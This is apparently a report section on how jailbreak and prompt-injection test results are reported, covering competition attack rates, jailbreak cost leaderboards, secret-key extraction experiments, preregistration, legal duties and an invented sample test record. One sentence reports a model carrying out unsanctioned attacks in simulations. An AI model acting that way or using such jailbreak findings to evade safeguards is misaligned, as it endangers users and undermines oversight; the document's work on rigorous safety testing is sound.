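Results from different developers are hard to compare. In an article on older models, VentureBeat noted that Anthropic reported preventing 96% of prompt injections when a model used tools, or 99.4% with extra safeguards. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini listed a score of 0.86 for handling conflicts between instructions of different rank. A buyer cannot tell from these figures which company's models resist prompt injection better.

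In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found little consistency in how developers report tests for dangerous capabilities, citing reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among their examples. Developers often leave out basic details of method. For instance, OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. This may have improved the test, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the developer documents it well. Some developers also test only with safeguards switched on, so a low score may hide a dangerous ability that a later jailbreak would expose.

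### What competitions and institutes publish

Public competitions produce far more attempts than most system cards describe. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) over a month in spring 2025. Thousands of participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to break rules in 44 specified ways. Gray Swan ranked the models by dividing successful attacks, or breaks, by the number of chats:

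Attack success rate = total breaks / total chats

The most robust model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, had 1,613 breaks in 110,089 chats, a rate of 1.47%. The least robust, Llama 3.3 70B, had a rate of 6.49%. The denominator includes every failed chat, even those by beginners, which makes Claude's rate look reassuring. Participants averaged one break per 68 chats on Claude and one per 15 on Llama. If each chat had an independent 1.47% chance of success, an attacker who held 100 chats would have a 77% chance of at least one break.

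Gray Swan reports that participants broke every model many times for every behaviour. The final standings support this, as the top five participants each finished with 924 unique breaks and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Since 924 is 21 times 44, each of the five may well have broken every behaviour on all but one of the models, although Gray Swan does not explain the total.

The success rates are still useful for comparing models, because participants did not know which model they were attacking and so could not concentrate on a famous one. But Gray Swan kept seven models anonymous in the published results at the request of the laboratories that made them. These seven ranked between ninth and eighteenth. Gray Swan named all of the top eight and the three weakest, so the laboratories did not simply hide the worst results. It does not state whether the laboratories asked for anonymity before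 or after seeing the scores. If they asked afterwards, readers have more reason to suspect selective reporting.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, helped analyse another Gray Swan competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 participants against 13 models. Participants broke every model at least once. The post says the models differed sharply, but it doesn't name them or give an attack success rate for each.

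CAISI also reports that attacks that worked on robust models were likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A report of failed attacks should therefore state where the attacks came from, because attacks collected for working on a weak model are an easy test for a strong one.

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that safeguards are improving, although vulnerabilities remain. In his talk on the institute's work, Davies said that his team needed about 30 minutes to break some developers' latest models and about five hours to break others. The time also depends on the request, because developers have concentrated on a subset of misuse requests. Some requests outside that subset take his team only about ten minutes. A model can therefore look robust in its system card and still produce toxic text that users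 post online soon after its release.

UK AISI depends on cooperation from developers and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, but it has published findings they would probably not welcome. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This suggests that the institute has some independence in practice, though outsiders cannot tell which results it has not published.

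FAR.AI's security leaderboard comes closer to a complete public record. It names the four models and the week of the test, and it estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard gives a minimum cost of about $14,000. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that these two models "held against every attack we ran" and added that this was not a certificate of safety.

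The quoted phrase is broader than the measurement. Timm and colleagues set a 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak, so one that worked on 70% of the requests in an area of misuse would not have changed either model's score of zero. The adaptive methods they left out include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which UK AISI had introduced in February 2026 as a way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard provides no evidence on whether that method would work against these two newer models.

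| Report | Attempts | Effort | Attackers' access | Model version | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card | Up to 200 per test | Measured in attempts | Several settings, with and without safeguards | Named | Included in the success rates |
| Gray Swan | Given for each model | One month; no hours | Chats with anonymous agents, many with simulated tools | 15 of 22 named | Counted; sponsoring laboratories get the full data |
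| CAISI | Total only | Number of participants; no hours | Hidden instructions in material that agents read | None named | No count for each model; CAISI receives attack data |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 jailbreaks per model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Fixed attacks that do not adapt to the target | Named, with the test week | Counts and success rates; some attacks held back |

None of these reports gives hours of work divided by the attackers' skill, which readers would need to estimate how an expert would fare.

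### Registering tests in advance

These reports may mislead even if every figure in them is accurate, because readers do not know which tests are missing. A public register would help. Testers would enter each test before it began and add the result afterwards. If the register listed ten tests of an assistant and only three had results, readers would know to ask about the other seven.

Medicine and psychology already use registration, and registered reports in psychology contain far more null findings than ordinary papers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies similar discipline to experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles: valid measures, a sound basis for causal claims, clear limits on generalising, adequate statistics, and transparency. It cites evidence that only about half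 of published claims in the social and behavioural sciences hold up when other researchers test them with new data. It also warns that researchers make many hidden choices, including the prompts, the model's settings and the analysis. Unless they fix a plan in advance, they can make those choices after seeing the results.

These guidelines concern people's performance, but studies of attackers involve many of the same choices. For example, the null finding from Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers bounty would have deserved much less trust if the company had waited until after reading the reports to define success as getting answers to all ten questions.

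Registration does not suit adaptive attacks perfectly, since attackers decide each step after seeing the last reply. The two-week team could register the goal, the model version, its access, its budget of hours, the judge and the stopping rule, but not its prompts. McCaslin and colleagues suggest another useful entry by asking developers to state which results would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered those conditions beforehand.

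Outsiders also need a way to notice unregistered tests, because a developer could try an attack privately, see it fail and then register the same test as if it were new. Registration is easier to enforce for outside testers, because a developer or competition organiser can make it a condition of access. Each entry should set a publication date, so that readers do not take a few weeks of silence as a sign that the testers found a flaw.

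### A minimum record

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes the broadest proposal for what testers should report, a code of research practice with eight principles: transparency, full reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, lasting access to research materials, red-teaming, an account of uncertainty, and relevance to decisions. Full reporting explicitly includes failures and null findings. Navaie would also require every red-team report to include a threat model, the limits on the attack, the criteria for success, and a public summary.

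Those four items would not be enough for a report of resistance. A reader could know the threat model and the success criteria but not that a sixth of the attempts had timed out. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, fills several gaps. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty and any check of an automated judge against human judgments. They also report how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

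STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities, while the trial guidelines cover experiments with people. Neither covers a campaign of jailbreak attempts, although most of the fields in STREAM would apply to one with little change.

The field for the model version matters because versions of the same model can differ in how well they resist attack. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. In 53 of them (73.6%), readers could not identify the exact model, and none of the papers discussed the problem. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential and ran 1,000 attack attempts on each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%, so a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo"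 could have reported either figure.

The version number of a downloadable model may not be enough to identify what was tested, because people often run a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the same experiment, 4-bit copies of Llama 2 7B from two sources revealed the key in 4.0% and 29.6% of attempts. Evertz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the precision and the exact copy, as well as the date and method of access for commercial models. Their experiment used older models and one kind of secret, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current systems.

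A minimum record should also show who checked the attempts recorded as failures. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by the AI Security Lab at AI4I, covers hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. The researchers had every apparent success assessed a second time. This removes false alarms, but only checking the recorded failures can find successes that the first judge missed.

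### Independent replication

A complete record makes replication possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and safety, including three on red-teaming and safety evaluation. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do so runs up to 27.8%. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common, which is reasonable if "common" means more than a quarter of papers. One person coded all ten papers, and a larger study with two coders is under way.

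Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 for no evidence of a practice to 2 for meeting the standard. All eight scored 0 on full reporting, the principle that covers failures and null findings. Navaie's text describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but the table shows that result only for the two red-teaming papers, with averages of 0.75 to 1 for the other groups. Navaie chose the eight papers as illustrations, so the scores are weak evidence about the field as a whole, though they are still a poor sign for the reporting of null findings.

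Navaie proposes a lottery to make replication more common. A conference or funder would commit in advance to having outsiders verify a fixed share of important safety claims, then pick the claims at random. Researchers could not avoid scrutiny by steering attention towards their strongest work. If outsiders repeated one test in ten at full cost, the average cost per test would rise by 10%.

A lottery works for a commercial model only if the tested version still exists, so the developer would need to keep a frozen copy, with the same filters, available to approved testers for some months. A second team should also design some attacks of its own. If it only reran the first team's prompts, it would check the reported results but learn little about how well the model resists other attackers.

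### The right to publish

A developer that can veto publication can choose which test results readers see. Suppose five outside teams test an assistant and two of them break it. If the developer allows only the other three to publish, every published report will be true, but together they will badly mislead readers about how well the assistant resists attack. Readers would also see only failed attacks if all five teams had failed, so they cannot tell from the published reports whether the developer blocked any others.

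A better contract would settle the terms before anyone knew the result. The developer could read a draft for a fixed period, correct factual errors and ask the team to remove details that would help attackers. It could not withhold the result or the model's name and version, or change the publication date. If the two sides disagreed about a sensitive detail, an outside reviewer could decide, and the report would state what the team had left out. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark came close to this by giving developers notice but only a very narrow right to decline publication.

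Even with a ban on vetoes, testers remain under some pressure because a company may deny a critical tester access to its next model. A contract for a single test cannot easily prevent that. Public funding or access through a government institute would make testers less dependent on one company. Until such support is available, reports should disclose who paid, who supplied access and what the testers could do that an ordinary user could not. Navaie's code requires the same disclosures.

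### What the law requires

The rules closest to a reporting duty apply to developers of the most capable models, and none would require the two-week team to publish its results.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Under Measure 7.3 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report that includes the results of their model evaluations. This duty applies whatever the outcome, so it covers relevant tests that found no failure. Measure 10.2 calls for a public summary of the report only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and companies may remove sensitive material.

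Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. Misleading claims in advertisements fall under consumer law instead. Navaie lists mandatory reporting of null and negative findings among the duties that the proposed code would add to those in the EU code. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Navaie attributes article numbers from the AI Act to the EU code.

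California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new frontier model (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). A jailbreak test that found no successful attacks belongs in the summary if it was part of such an assessment. The law does not require developers to report the number of attempts, the error rate in judging whether attacks succeeded, or a list of failed attacks.

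The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so an exaggerated claim about ordinary prompt injection would usually fall outside the ban.

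New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, had a stronger record-keeping rule. It required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. It also prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements or omissions in the documents it required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The agreed version provides for penalties, including for false statements, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the other two, it does not give the public a complete list of the tests a developer ran, so a register would still be useful.

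### Cost, gaming and confidentiality

Developers may object that careful reporting costs money and helps competitors who skip it. Navaie accepts that a laboratory that adopted the code alone would be at a disadvantage and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators impose the same requirements on everyone. Funders could also set aside 5% to 10% of their safety-research budgets for verification.

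The burden depends on how people use the result. Navaie's code has few requirements for exploratory work and the most for claims that support a decision to release a model. The two-week team's log already contains nearly everything needed for a basic record, and filling one in would take hours rather than weeks. Replication takes much more work, so it makes sense to reserve it for claims that a developer or public agency intends to rely on.

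People can game any checklist by satisfying its wording with as little effort as possible. Navaie proposes random audits, digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to files, and a public channel for corrections. These measures can expose falsified records but not a weak test that was recorded honestly. A developer could hire inexperienced attackers, log every attempt correctly and report that nobody broke the model. A positive control, in which the same attackers try to break a system with a known weakness, is a better safeguard against this because inexperienced attackers would probably fail there too. Testers could still choose an easy control, so someone other than the developer should choose it.

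Although confidentiality seems to conflict most directly with full reporting, testers can publish evidence that a test took place without publishing the attacks. Navaie compares this with medicine, where drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects but keep manufacturing methods secret. The code offers four levels of disclosure, and the last column shows how they apply to the two-week team.

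| Level | What researchers release | What the two-week team could do |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data and overall results | Publish the record and all prompts |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without sensitive details | Publish the record and describe the types of attack |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material for approved outsiders | Give the log to two independent reviewers |
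| L3: delayed release | A notice now and the material later | Announce the test and release the prompts when they are no longer sensitive |

The team could combine levels, for example by publishing the record under L1 and sharing the log under L2. To prevent "too dangerous to publish" from becoming an excuse, Navaie would have a committee approve each restriction, sign a public notice and set a review date. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside subject expert. When company research involves proprietary knowledge, the internal safety team can replace the outside subject expert. Important safety claims still need a named external reviewer, but that person may struggle to challenge colleagues if only they understand the system.

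### A filled-in record

The following record is invented. It shows how the two-week team could report its null finding on one page while keeping its prompts private.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | Entered in a public register on 25 May 2026, with publication fixed for 14 July |
| Question | Can someone with an ordinary account obtain complete instructions for one named task within two weeks? |
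| System | Assistant A, version 2026-05-12, through the developer's paid interface, 1–14 June 2026; input and output filters on, no tools |
| Access | Ordinary account with a higher limit on messages; the team had read the public description of the filters but could not see their scores |
| Effort | 210 hours: 150 by two experienced testers and 60 by a beginner |
| Attacks | 2,500 valid attempts with known attacks, from 100 templates that had worked on other models; 900 valid attempts in one adaptive search |
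| Definition of success | Complete, usable instructions; fixed at registration |
| Outcomes | 4,000 attempts: no recorded successes, 3,400 recorded failures, 600 inconclusive because of timeouts |
| Judge | Caught 195 of 300 answers known to be harmful (65%); a person checked 300 recorded refusals and found no missed successes |
| Positive control | The known attacks succeeded 61 times in 2,500 attempts on an earlier version with a known weakness; an outside reviewer chose the version |
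| Near misses | Three answers with relevant general information; reported privately to the developer on 16 June |
| Conclusion | With 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts with known attacks would succeed on this version; the adaptive search supports no comparable figure |
| What would refute the null finding | Complete instructions for the same task from the same version, under the same conditions |
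| Withheld material | Prompts and full answers, because some attacks may work on other models; two independent reviewers hold the log, and the team will reconsider on 14 January 2027 |
| Funding and publication rights | A charity paid for the work; the developer provided free access and read a draft for 14 days, but could not block publication |
| Replication | None yet; the developer will keep this version available to approved testers until 31 December 2026 |
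| Further results | The team may publish more results on any system it tests |
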